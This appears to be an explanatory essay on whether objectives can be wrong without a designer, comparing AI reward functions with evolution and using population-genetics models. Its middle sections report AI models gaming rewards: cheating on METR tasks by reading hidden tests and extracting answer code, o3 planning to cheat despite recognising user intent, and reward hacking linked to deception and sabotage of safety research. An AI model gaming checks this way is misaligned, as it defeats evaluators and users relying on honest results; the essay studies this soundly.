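# Whether an objective needs a designer to be right or wrong, in AI systems and in brains

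## What does it mean to call an objective right or wrong?

In machine learning, an objective function is a rule that scores each outcome or behaviour, and training or search changes a system to raise or lower that score. Engineers often write the rule as a loss, which is a score that training lowers. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that flipping the sign lets the same method raise a score instead. Engineers sometimes conclude that an objective was wrong because it rewarded something other than what they wanted. People make similar judgements about brains, which contain signals that work rather like objectives. They say that a craving for sugar is badly tuned to a world of supermarkets, or that an addict's reward system has gone wrong. But natural selection, which built the brain, had no intention that these signals could fail to capture, as the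 engineers did.

Suppose a team trains a robot to tidy an office by giving it one point for every item of rubbish it collects. The team members are the robot's designers, where a designer is someone who represents a purpose in advance and builds or trains a system to serve it. Their points make up a reward function, an objective function that scores an agent's situation step by step and from which the agent learns. At first the robot moves more or less at random. Each time it earns a point, the training procedure makes the actions it took shortly before a little more likely, and after many thousands of rounds the robot collects rubbish quickly and reliably.

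Training of this kind keeps some ways of behaving and drops others. The selection criterion is the property that actually determines which variants stay, whether or not anyone chose it. If the team trains fifty robots and keeps the one with the most points, the criterion is points. If an engineer instead keeps whichever robot finishes first, the criterion is speed, even though the reward function doesn't include speed. Living things also vary, and some variants spread while others die out without anyone selecting them. Biologists describe this process using fitness, the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves compared with its rivals.

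### What the team wanted, what it wrote, what the robot learned

The team wanted a clean office, but its objective gave one point per item picked up, and a robot can score well on that without keeping the office clean. Suppose there are ten items on the floor. A robot that picks them up and stops earns ten points. One that then tips out its bin and starts again, four times over, earns fifty, and the floor is a mess for most of the afternoon. Russell and Norvig (1995) warned in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* that if we measure success by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning. They add that we really want to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. The cleaning robot has been a stock example ever since. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes one that makes work for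 itself in much the same way, and another that closes its eyes because it is rewarded for not seeing any mess.

These are thought experiments, but the effect is easy to produce. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a simulated floor of 25 squares, with dirt on four and a bin on another. The written reward counted the squares that a cheap sensor did not read as dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much reward as picking it up. The intended reward counted only dirt that reached the bin. After 500 practice episodes, the trained agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the written reward and zero on the intended one. Osei also wrote two policies by hand, one that always hid the dirt and one that always delivered it, and ran both on twenty random layouts. The hiding policy averaged 24.0 on the written reward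 and the delivery policy 23.9, so the written reward was almost the same whether or not the agent did what the designer wanted. Osei built the gap in on purpose and trained the agent on a single layout, so the experiment does not show how often such gaps occur in practice, but it does show how easily ordinary training can find one.

The trained system itself also pursues a goal, which can differ from the reward function. Training scores the robot's behaviour and keeps whatever inner workings produced high-scoring behaviour, rather than copying the reward function into the robot. Quite different goals can produce the same behaviour in the situations that come up during training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose goal is to maximise the number of times it sweeps a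 dusty floor. The robot scores well during training because sweeping dusty floors cleans them. Later it finds that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor, and it does so to have more dusty floors to sweep.

Hubinger and colleagues use this case and others to distinguish two problems. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and what the designer wanted. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the training objective and the goal the trained system pursues. Only outer misalignment is a fault in the objective. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) makes the same distinction and says inner misalignment can arise even when an AI's creators "did a fine job" of specifying the objective.

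Behaviour alone may not reveal which of the two mismatches has occurred. If the office robot tips out its bin, the team may have given it a point for each item it picked up, so that it is doing exactly what earns points. But suppose the team had instead given points only for a clear floor at the end of the day, and the bin in the training office had a lid the robot could not open. Picking things up was then the only way to get a clear floor, and the robot may have come to pursue picking things up. In a new office, where the lid is looser, it tips out the rubbish. The revised rule would give this behaviour a low score, so the fault lies in what the robot learned from the rule. The two mismatches can even cancel out. A robot trained on one point per item might, by luck, end up pursuing clear floors, as the team had hoped, even though it would be inner misaligned by definition.

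Hubinger and colleagues apply "inner" only to systems that search among possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an internally represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but has no goal. Many trained systems may be closer to the bottle cap than to the dust-scattering robot, and the concept of inner misalignment does not apply to those. Later usage is looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "goal misspecification" for cases where a developer or user gives a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, and "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Its example of the latter is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

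### Why an objective cannot certify itself

If the team left the company and only the reward function remained, one point per item, nothing in the function would settle whether it was a good one. An inspector could check that the code runs and that the robot scores high, but the bin-tipping robot scores highest of all. The difference between the reward function and what the team wanted exists only for someone with access to both. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes an objective function as a proxy for what people want a system to do, and adds that the proxy and the true objective are identical from the system's "point of view" (the quotation marks are his).

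*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) considers a household robot and two reward functions, a "true" one and a "proxy". Cleaning the attic scores 1 on both. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 2 on the true function and 0 on the proxy. In this setting, a pair of functions is hackable exactly when they rank some two sets of rooms, A and B, in opposite orders, so that J₁(A) > J₁(B) while J₂(A) < J₂(B), where J₁ and J₂ are the total scores on the two functions. The attic and the other two rooms meet this condition, so the pair is hackable. But the condition is symmetrical, and it still holds if the labels "true" and "proxy" are swapped. The mathematics shows only that the two functions disagree. The proxy counts as the one at fault because the true function stands for what somebody wants and the proxy does not, which is a fact from outside the mathematics.

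Calling an objective wrong therefore always means comparing it with a standard. People often leave the standard unstated, and sometimes they treat two standards as one. For example, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), definitions of AI misalignment share the idea of goals or behaviours that are "unintended or undesirable from a human perspective". Intention and desirability are different standards, since an unintended outcome can be welcome and people have intended some terrible things.

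The candidates for a standard, when the objective may belong to a machine or to an animal, are these:

- The author's purpose: the objective is wrong if it does not serve what the person who wrote or chose it wanted.
- A selected function, meaning the effect for which selection kept a trait, as it kept hearts because they pump blood: the objective is wrong if it fails to have that effect, which for a trait in general counts as malfunction.
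- Fitness: the objective is wrong if it leads its bearer to leave fewer copies or offspring than rivals do, whatever it may have done for the bearer's ancestors.
- The interests of the creature that has the objective: it is wrong if it makes that creature's life go worse.
- The creature's own considered judgement: the objective is wrong if the creature would reject it after thinking the matter through with the facts in view.
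- Ethics: the objective is wrong if it is bad to pursue, no matter who wants it or what produced it.

Even the first of these is ambiguous. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. Satisfying the first also leaves the last one open. LaCroix, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, divides the problem of aligning AI into a technical part, getting chosen values into a system, and a normative part, deciding which values to choose. A robot that throws out the tenants' belongings because its owner wants them gone has an objective that fits its author's purpose, whether or not that purpose is good. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, raise the same doubt about human preferences in general. They note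 that some people are sociopaths or sadists, and that it is far from obvious that AI systems should align with preferences.

The standards can also disagree about a single trait. A person with plenty to eat still finds sugar delicious. The taste steers them towards calories, which is plausibly why selection kept it. Eating too much sugar can damage their health, but if the harm comes late in life, it may have little effect on how many children they have. The person may know all this and still want dessert. Calling the craving "wrong" could therefore mean several things, some true and some false.

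### What happens without a designer

We don't need the whole list to judge the office robot's reward function. For most practical purposes, asking the team what it wanted to achieve settles whether the function was a good one. The brain's innate reward signals, such as pain or the taste of sugar when hungry, guide learning within a lifetime and play a role similar to that of the robot's points, but there is no team to ask what they were meant to achieve.

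*The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on AI systems that would learn the way brains do, defines two kinds of alignment. A system is outer aligned if its innate drives fire in a way that reflects how well it is following the designer's intentions. It is inner aligned if the appeal of an imagined plan accurately reflects the innate drives that the plan would trigger. The inner definition also works for a person, since one can compare what somebody finds attractive with what that person's innate drives in fact reward. But a person has no designer, so the outer definition doesn't apply, and the inner one provides no way to judge the drives themselves.

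Ordinary language tends to hide the absence of a designer. *Biomimetic alignment*, an essay on how an evolving animal might acquire a brain that learns from reward, describes the reward signals as the brain's "best guess" at what might be useful to optimise. A fish could be wired so that swimming towards a bigger animal with sharp teeth counts as a reward, and it would then get better at doing so. That looks like a bad guess, but a guess needs someone to make it, and here no one did. The wiring varied, and the fish with the worse wiring presumably got eaten. In an online discussion entitled *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe…*, one participant found it strange to speak of misalignment with "an objective nothing and nobody was aiming for". Comparisons between humans and evolution have the same problem, and Hubinger and colleagues, who use one to explain their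 terms, offer it only as an evocative analogy.

Without a designer, the first standard on the list no longer applies, and the question is whether any of the other five can replace it. Some of them don't depend on anyone having planned anything. An animal has interests whoever or whatever produced it, and a variant either leaves more offspring than its rivals or doesn't. But something can be bad for somebody without being faulty, as a flood is bad for a village. It is still unclear whether falling short of one of these standards makes an objective *wrong*, in the sense in which the team's reward function was wrong, or only bad for somebody.

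The main views differ on what can make an objective right or wrong. On the first, only an intention can, so calling an objective wrong when nobody intended anything is a figure of speech. On the second, selection can too, because a trait that spread because of one of its effects can fail by not producing that effect. On the third, an objective is right or wrong relative to some standard, which need not come from a designer. A brain's reward signals might then be wrong by the standard of the animal's interests but right by the standard of its fitness, so the claim that they are wrong is incomplete until the speaker specifies the standard.

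## What makes an objective wrong when people wrote it?

The view that only an intention can make an objective right or wrong should be most convincing when there is a designer to ask. The office team can compare its rule of one point per item with the clean office it wanted, and call the difference outer misalignment. But this assumes that the team wanted something definite even in situations it hadn't considered. Often the best record of what designers wanted is the reward they wrote, and that reward is what we are trying to judge.

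### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to infer the intended reward from the written one. In its example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she sets no penalty for it, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive into any lava it encounters.

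Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice intended, but only for the kind of place she had in mind when she wrote it. On a map of grass and dirt, a reward that penalises lava produces the same driving as one that ignores it, so Alice's writing the second is no evidence that she would have rejected the first. They compare this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The hearer can't draw that conclusion about a basket the speaker never looked into.

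The first step is a model of how Alice comes to write one reward and not another:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] )

Here w* is the list of weights Alice intends, such as minus 1 for each square of dirt, and w̃ is the list she writes down. M̃ is the environment she has in mind. A route through it is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts the route's squares of dirt, grass and lava and records whether it reaches the target. The route's score on the reward Alice intends, w* · φ(ξ), is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its intended weight. E is the average of that score over the routes the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one of the best available. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total over all the rewards she could have written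 gives a probability. Alice is therefore likely to write a reward if it would make the robot do what she wants in the environment she has in mind.

Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) · P(w*)

P(w*) is how likely each candidate for the intended reward was before the robot saw what Alice wrote.

An example with invented numbers shows what the inference can and can't do. Suppose Alice's map has two routes to the target, one over four squares of dirt and the other over four squares of grass. She could write a reward that sends the robot along either route. She writes one that favors the dirt, with 10 points for reaching the target, minus 1 per square of dirt and minus 1.5 per square of grass. Suppose also that there are three candidates for the reward she intended. Candidate A is the reward she wrote. Candidate B is A with an added penalty of 100 per square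 of lava. Candidate C is A with the penalties for dirt and grass swapped.

Under A, the dirt route is worth 6 and the grass route 4. B gives the routes the same values as A, since neither route contains any lava. C reverses the values. With β set to 1, the chance that Alice writes the reward favouring dirt is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88, if she intended A or B, and 0.12 if she intended C. If the three candidates started out equally likely, the robot should now assign probabilities of 47% to A, 47% to B and 6% to C. The written reward is strong evidence against C, but it doesn't help the robot distinguish between A and B.

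On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut over three squares of lava or a detour over six squares of dirt. The shortcut earns 10 points under the written reward and the detour earns 4, but under candidate B the shortcut earns minus 290. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot score each route by the candidate that gives it the lowest reward, so the detour scores far higher. Averaging over the candidates would be less safe. If another candidate, as likely as B, added 100 points for each square of lava, it would cancel out B's penalty and the robot would drive over the lava.

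"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. Robots that inferred the intended reward ran into lava less often than robots that took the written one literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. All the methods did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. A robot that avoids whatever its designer overlooked will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot can't infer an intended reward unless something close to it is among the candidate rewards it considers.

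The model also requires w* to have an entry for lava, although Alice never thought about lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly". That seems fair for lava, since Alice would answer immediately if asked. It also seems fair for the example in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), where someone writes a reward for a self-driving car with clear weather in mind and leaves out slowing down on wet roads. The method in that paper combines the rewards a designer writes for several environments, treating each as further evidence of the true reward. More evidence helps when there is already an answer to find, but if Alice would hesitate, or would answer differently depending on how the question was worded, there may be no definite w* to infer.

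### What the evaluators meant

Sometimes the intention behind an objective is clear enough that we can judge a system's behaviour against it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

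METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours. The interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later METR report, described the capabilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

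The model did the same things under all three ways of scoring. Its exploits count as failures because METR set the tasks to find out how well it does software work, and reading the hidden tests is not that work. If METR had wanted to know whether the model could find security holes in a testing system, some of the same runs would have been successes. The verdict isn't arbitrary, because there is usually a right way to count a run given the evaluators' purpose, but the log of the run alone isn't enough to determine it.

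Whether a training reward is wrong can also depend on its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The reward is faulty for anyone who wants stacked blocks. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that exploiting a loophole is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour. They place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped win the game, because both were surprising ways to score well. They know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. The purpose is enough to judge these two cases, because the programmers wanted to win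 at Go and the researchers did not want an upside-down block. It helps less with solutions in between, where the designers themselves may be unsure what to think.

What designers permit can also affect what a model learns. In a review titled *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) reports that when models at Anthropic learned reward hacking in training (scoring highly by a route the designers didn't intend), they also became much more likely to deceive and to sabotage safety research. One of the more successful remedies is to tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. The exploit can still earn the same reward, but the model is now following instructions when it uses the exploit. Rogero adds that this remedy has known gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

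### Vague intentions

What designers intended can't settle whether a behavior is wrong if their intention doesn't cover it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes runs of a programming task in which a model wrongly assumed that answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit the model had picked up by hacking rewards in training, but conceded that it isn't clear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating. The people who set the task hadn't decided in advance how to classify this behavior, and probably had no reason to.

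A written objective can leave out the important part of what its designer intended. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies reasoning tasks in which an automatic checker decides whether an answer is correct. It finds that models exploit assumptions about correctness built into the checker, and so pass without doing the reasoning the task was meant to require. Suppose the task is to find a general rule that fits a set of examples, and the checker accepts anything that yields all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A list of the positive examples would pass, even though the designer wanted a general rule and assumed the word "rule" made that clear.

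Vague instructions don't explain most reward hacking, though. After OpenAI's model o3 had produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer likely intended. METR ran each version only twenty times, so the rise may be chance, but the request didn't help. The older boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points had no concept of a race, so it couldn't recognise what its designers wanted. o3 could recognise the user's intention, but its training had still left it inclined to do something else.

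More recent figures vary widely between models and between tests. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward-hacking rates from the security company Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* covers a separate test by the Center for AI Safety, which looks for shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1% on the first test and 11% on the second. The difference in tasks may explain the whole gap, but readers still need to know what the testers counted as cheating to interpret either percentage.

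### Intentions that several people share

Designers usually work in groups, often for somebody else. LaCroix compares aligning AI with principal-agent problems, in which a principal appoints an agent to act for it. In some of his examples the principal is a group, such as shareholders or voters. He cites a result from economics: if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, even when their aims conflict. The result assumes that there is something the principal would have done.

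A group may have no single intention. Suppose three people on the office team rank what they want from the robot. One ranks tidiness first, then quiet, then speed. Another ranks them quiet, speed, tidiness, and the third ranks them speed, tidiness, quiet. Two of the three prefer tidiness to quiet, two prefer quiet to speed, and two prefer speed to tidiness. Whatever the robot puts first, a majority would prefer something else. The team could agree on a procedure, such as letting the manager decide, and an objective would then be right or wrong depending on whether it matched the manager's decision. But the procedure creates the group's intention, and a different procedure would have made a different objective the right one.

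### Intentions that come after the result

Designers sometimes discover what they want by seeing a result they don't want. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one case in unusual detail. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, staff checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. They later traced the habit to a reward they had written for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was supposed to be playful. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that didn't. The habit also spread to answers given without the personality, and OpenAI's reuse of model-written text in later training probably contributed.

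OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But it also says the goblins are "a delightful or annoying quirk", depending on whom you ask, and it published a command for users who want them back. These responses don't settle whether the reward was wrong when OpenAI wrote it.

One answer is that the reward was wrong from the start, because it didn't match what its designers already intended. They wanted playful answers that wouldn't grate, and frequent goblin metaphors grate. On this view they later applied an old intention to a new case, as Alice would if someone showed her the lava. The other answer is that nobody had a view about goblins until there were too many of them, and the staff then formed one. If so, the reward became wrong by a standard that didn't exist when it was written. A rough test is to imagine asking the designers beforehand. Alice would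 have said the same about lava before the accident as after it. Some of the goblin team might have said that a few goblins sounded fun, which suggests that their case lies somewhere between the two answers.

Relying too heavily on people's later approval is risky in practice because a system can change what they approve of. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give good directions, or it could make their preferences easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. If the standard is whatever users endorse after seeing the result, the system could meet it either way. The designers' earlier intentions may be vague, but at least the system can't change them.

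### Objectives that nobody wants for their own sake

Language models raise a different difficulty. Developers first pretrain the model, which means training it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. The loss for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so confident wrong predictions produce a large loss.

Suppose ten otherwise identical passages name the capital of Australia, and seven name Canberra while three name Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A second model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of about 1.39. The second model scores much worse on the objective, though anyone who wanted to know the capital would prefer it. Developers don't want a model that imitates people's mistakes, but they use the objective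 because predicting text well requires a great deal of knowledge and skill, which later training can put to better use.

It is more sensible to judge an objective by whether it helps, as one stage of a longer procedure, to produce the system its designer wants than by whether it matches what the designer wants. The stricter test seems too harsh, because the pretraining objective would fail it in every language model. In the boat race, the designers gave points for hitting blocks along the course only to help the program learn to finish quickly. That objective was wrong because hitting the same blocks over and over scored higher than finishing, not because the designers had no interest in the blocks themselves.

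### When the purpose itself is bad

LaCroix's list of agents includes a mechanic who may profit from running up needless expense for the customer. Suppose this mechanic trains a program to diagnose faults in cars and rewards it by the size of the bill that customers accept. The program learns to recommend replacing sound parts. It hasn't exploited a loophole, and the mechanic wouldn't change anything, but the customers would, and they have good reason to call the objective bad.

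The customers' complaint is that the program costs them money for nothing. They didn't write the reward and may never have heard of the program, and someone too young or too ill to have any view about car repairs could be wronged in the same way. So appealing to the customers' intentions doesn't save the idea that intentions alone decide whether an objective is wrong.

Purposes can also be bad for the people who have them. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a badly specified wish, since he didn't say that he meant to exclude his food and his family. But if Midas had thought of both and still wanted them turned to gold, the wish would have been perfectly specified and still terrible, because he would be unable to eat and his daughter would turn to gold.

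A defender of the intention view can reply that these criticisms apply to the mechanic and Midas, not to their objectives, which did what they were meant to do. This is right in one sense of "wrong", which is failing to do what the author wanted. The mechanic's reward already matches his purpose, so an engineer can't repair the program by making the match closer. But criticising his purpose also requires a standard, and the mechanic can't be its source, because he is content. If every standard had to come from a designer, criticising his purpose would require a second designer who had intended something for the mechanic, and criticising *that* intention would require a third. Anyone who thinks the mechanic gave his program a bad objective is already using a standard that no designer supplied.

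## Does evolution have an objective?

People who call humans "misaligned" with evolution also use a standard that no designer supplied. They usually say that evolution optimised us for fitness, which treats natural selection as a training run and fitness as its objective function. This could mean that evolution represents a goal, as the office team had an idea of a clean office before anyone wrote a reward. It could also mean only that evolution has a selection criterion, or that selection raises a fixed score, much as training lowers a loss.

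The claim that evolution represents a goal is false. Representing a goal requires a description of an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and natural selection involves only births, deaths and inheritance. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, takes Darwin's central point to be that selection works automatically and without foresight. A mutation that helps its bearers breed this year spreads even if it will drive the species extinct in a thousand years. The other two claims are harder to judge without looking at what selection does step by step.

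### Selection as an algorithm

Selection needs a population of variants, a difference in how many copies they leave, and repetition. In the simplest case, organisms reproduce without sex and offspring are exactly like their parent. Let p be a variant's share of the population and w its fitness, counted here as the average number of copies it leaves in the next generation. Let w̄ be the mean fitness of the whole population. The variant's share in the next generation is then

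p′ = p × w / w̄

A variant's share of the population grows if it leaves more copies than average and shrinks if it leaves fewer. This process repeats each generation, starting from the new shares. Mutation occasionally adds new variants, but nothing steers it towards useful ones.

Suppose two variants start with equal shares of a population and have constant fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0. Mean fitness starts at 1.05. After one generation, the fitter variant has a share of 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or about 52.4%, and mean fitness has risen to about 1.052. The fitter variant passes 99% after 49 generations. Mean fitness approaches 1.1 and levels off there unless a better variant appears.

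Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also works by repeating a small step, but it starts from a loss that engineers fix beforehand. Suppose a system has one adjustable number, θ, and the engineers choose the loss (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. The method moves θ downhill by a fraction of the slope. If that fraction is a tenth, θ moves to 0.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The formula for the loss determines where θ goes next and stays the same as θ changes.

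Selection doesn't calculate a slope, though we can rewrite the update rule so that it looks like a method that does. *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* gives the change in the share of one of two competing gene variants as

Δq = p × q × (w₂ − w₁) / w̄

where q is that variant's share, p is its rival's, and w₂ and w₁ are their fitnesses. When the fitnesses are constant, w₂ − w₁ is exactly the slope of mean fitness. If the second variant's fitness is higher by 0.1, each extra percentage point of share adds 0.001 to the mean. The population then climbs mean fitness much as gradient descent goes down a loss, and it slows as one variant runs out.

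In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher published a general result of this kind, his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". For the two variants here, it means that the rise in mean fitness over a generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each variant's fitness is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0025, and dividing by 1.05 gives 0.0024, which is how much mean fitness rose. Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that people found the theorem so suggestive because a variance can't be negative, so the theorem appears to imply that selection can never lower mean fitness.

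### When mean fitness falls

The two variants had constant fitnesses, but an organism's fitness often depends on which others are around. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs, and each type either always cooperates or always defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs the prisoner's dilemma.

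If 90% of the population are cooperators, a cooperator leaves 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 offspring on average, and a defector leaves 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Mean fitness is 2.89. Under the update rule, the cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 2.7 / 2.89, or about 84%. Both types now do worse because they meet fewer cooperators, and mean fitness drops to about 2.82. If this continues, defectors take over and mean fitness falls towards 1, the lowest value for any mixture of the two types.

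Selection works the same way as before. At 90% cooperation, a slightly larger share of cooperators would raise mean fitness. But the update rule depends only on the difference between the two types' fitnesses, and defectors' fitness is higher by 1.9, so the share of cooperators falls and mean fitness falls with it.

Something similar can happen with trees. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the writer Kaj Sotala describes a textbook's example of bushes, some of which evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The tall plants get more water and nutrients, so they spread. Once they are everywhere, they shade one another while still putting resources into their trunks, and the population bears less fruit than the bushes did. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms but were afraid*, calls this a race that a species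 runs with itself. Each tree's success makes the next generation taller, so a tree has to be taller still to stay ahead.

Perhaps selection raises some other fixed score in these cases. In the prisoner's dilemma it always raises the share of defectors, so we could call that the score, although we would have chosen it by seeing which type won. *Modelling optimal behavioural strategies in structured populations using a novel theoretical framework* defines an "evolutionary fitness" in roughly this way, as a function that ranks strategies by which outcompetes which. Such a function is never unique, because any other function that gives the same ranking would work equally well. It can also depend on the population's starting point.

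In some cases, no fixed score can rank competing types in the order that they replace each other. Sotala describes bacteria that make both a toxin and its antidote, so they kill defenceless rivals and spread. Once every survivor is immune, bacteria that make only the antidote save energy and replace them. When the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too, and defenceless bacteria take over until toxin-makers return. If each winner had a higher fixed score than the type it replaced, toxin-makers would have to score higher than defenceless bacteria, defenceless bacteria higher than antidote-only bacteria, and antidote-only bacteria higher than toxin-makers, which is impossible. The update rule still describes every stage of the cycle, so selection can operate without raising any fixed score of the competing types.

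### Fisher's theorem and its shifting standard

Mean fitness can fall even though Fisher's theorem is true. George Price explained how in 1972. On his reading, the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would have occurred if each gene's average effect on fitness had stayed as it was at the start of the generation.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large the difference can be. If the fitnesses had stayed at 2.7 and 4.6 while the cooperators' share fell from 90% to 84%, mean fitness would have risen by 0.112, because more of the population would belong to the type with 4.6 offspring. That rise is exactly the variance in fitness, 0.325, divided by the mean, 2.89. But the fitnesses also fall, which lowers the mean by 0.187, so mean fitness drops by about 0.075 overall.

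In sexual species, the theorem also leaves out the effects of particular combinations of genes. It counts only the additive part of the variance, which can be predicted by adding up the average effects of single genes. Parents in effect pass on genes one at a time, so a gene that did well alongside a mother's other genes may do badly alongside her daughter's.

Grafen argues that the partial change is the right measure of what natural selection does, because the loss of 0.187 comes only after selection has acted, and a process without foresight can't be influenced by it. Birch disagrees because the defectors spread by natural selection and their spread lowered everyone's fitness, so leaving out the loss omits an effect of selection. Grafen may have the better measure of how strongly selection is acting at a given moment. But Birch is right about whether selection drives mean fitness upwards,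 because the answer has to include the loss.

Price was disappointed by the "shifting standard" of fitness in the theorem he had rescued, and hoped for a theorem in which fitness increased by some fixed standard. Grafen thinks there may be no such theorem. A new competitor, or a mutation in a pathogen, changes an organism's environment and so changes what counts as good design. Grafen accepts this as a fact about biology, but it makes fitness quite unlike the loss in gradient descent, whose formula stays the same throughout training.

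One of Grafen's simulations shows the standard shifting. In a population of constant size, animals compete for a resource by playing either Hawk, which fights, or Dove, which gives way. Over five years the share of Hawks rises from 10% to about 14%. In the first year selection adds about 0.0017 to mean fitness, by Fisher's measure, but an equal loss cancels the gain, so mean fitness remains exactly 1. In any population, mean fitness is always 1 if we measure each variant's fitness relative to the population's average, so selection can't raise it.

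### Organisms that seem to maximise

Biologists who study animal behaviour usually make a different claim: they expect each organism to act as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, whatever happens to mean fitness. The prisoner's dilemma fits this idea rather well. When everyone defects, each organism leaves one offspring and would leave none if it cooperated. Each is therefore doing the best it can given what the others do, even though mean fitness is as low as it can get.

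Grafen, in *The formal darwinism project in outline*, describes a long effort to put this way of thinking on a mathematical footing by connecting equations for gene frequencies to "optimisation programs". An optimisation program consists of a set of options and a quantity to make as large as possible. For a bird, the options might be to lay anything from one to eight eggs, and the quantity might be the number of young it can expect to raise, relative to the average bird. The equation on the genetic side is a simple form of one that Price devised:

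Δp̄ = Cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) / w̄

Here pᵢ is how much of a gene individual i carries, wᵢ is how many offspring that individual has, and Δp̄ is the change in the gene's average frequency. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring.

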